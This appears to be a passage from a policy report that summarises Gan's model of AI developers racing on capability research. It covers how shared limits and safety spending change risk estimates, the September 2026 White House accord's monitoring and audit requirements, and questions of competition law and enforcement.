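Limits on speed depend most on wide agreement. In Gan's model, if one of the three developers almost stops its capability research, the others reduce theirs only from 50% to 35% of their computing, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. A common rule binding all three would lower it to 6%. These numbers depend on a very high starting risk. If the risk began at 25%, a common rule would lower it to about 4%.

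The White House accord of September 2026 set no common limit on capability research. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that it asks its signatories to monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor and put a board committee in charge of oversight. Gan estimates that even if every developer put 25% of its computing into safety, the risk would fall only from 75% to 54%, because developers would also race faster. Adding a common limit on capability research would reduce the risk to 4%.

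A limit agreed between companies might raise questions under competition law, though Gan argues that regulators can distinguish it from an agreement to fix prices. The limit would also need outside enforcement, because each developer would gain by secretly speeding up once the others had slowed down.
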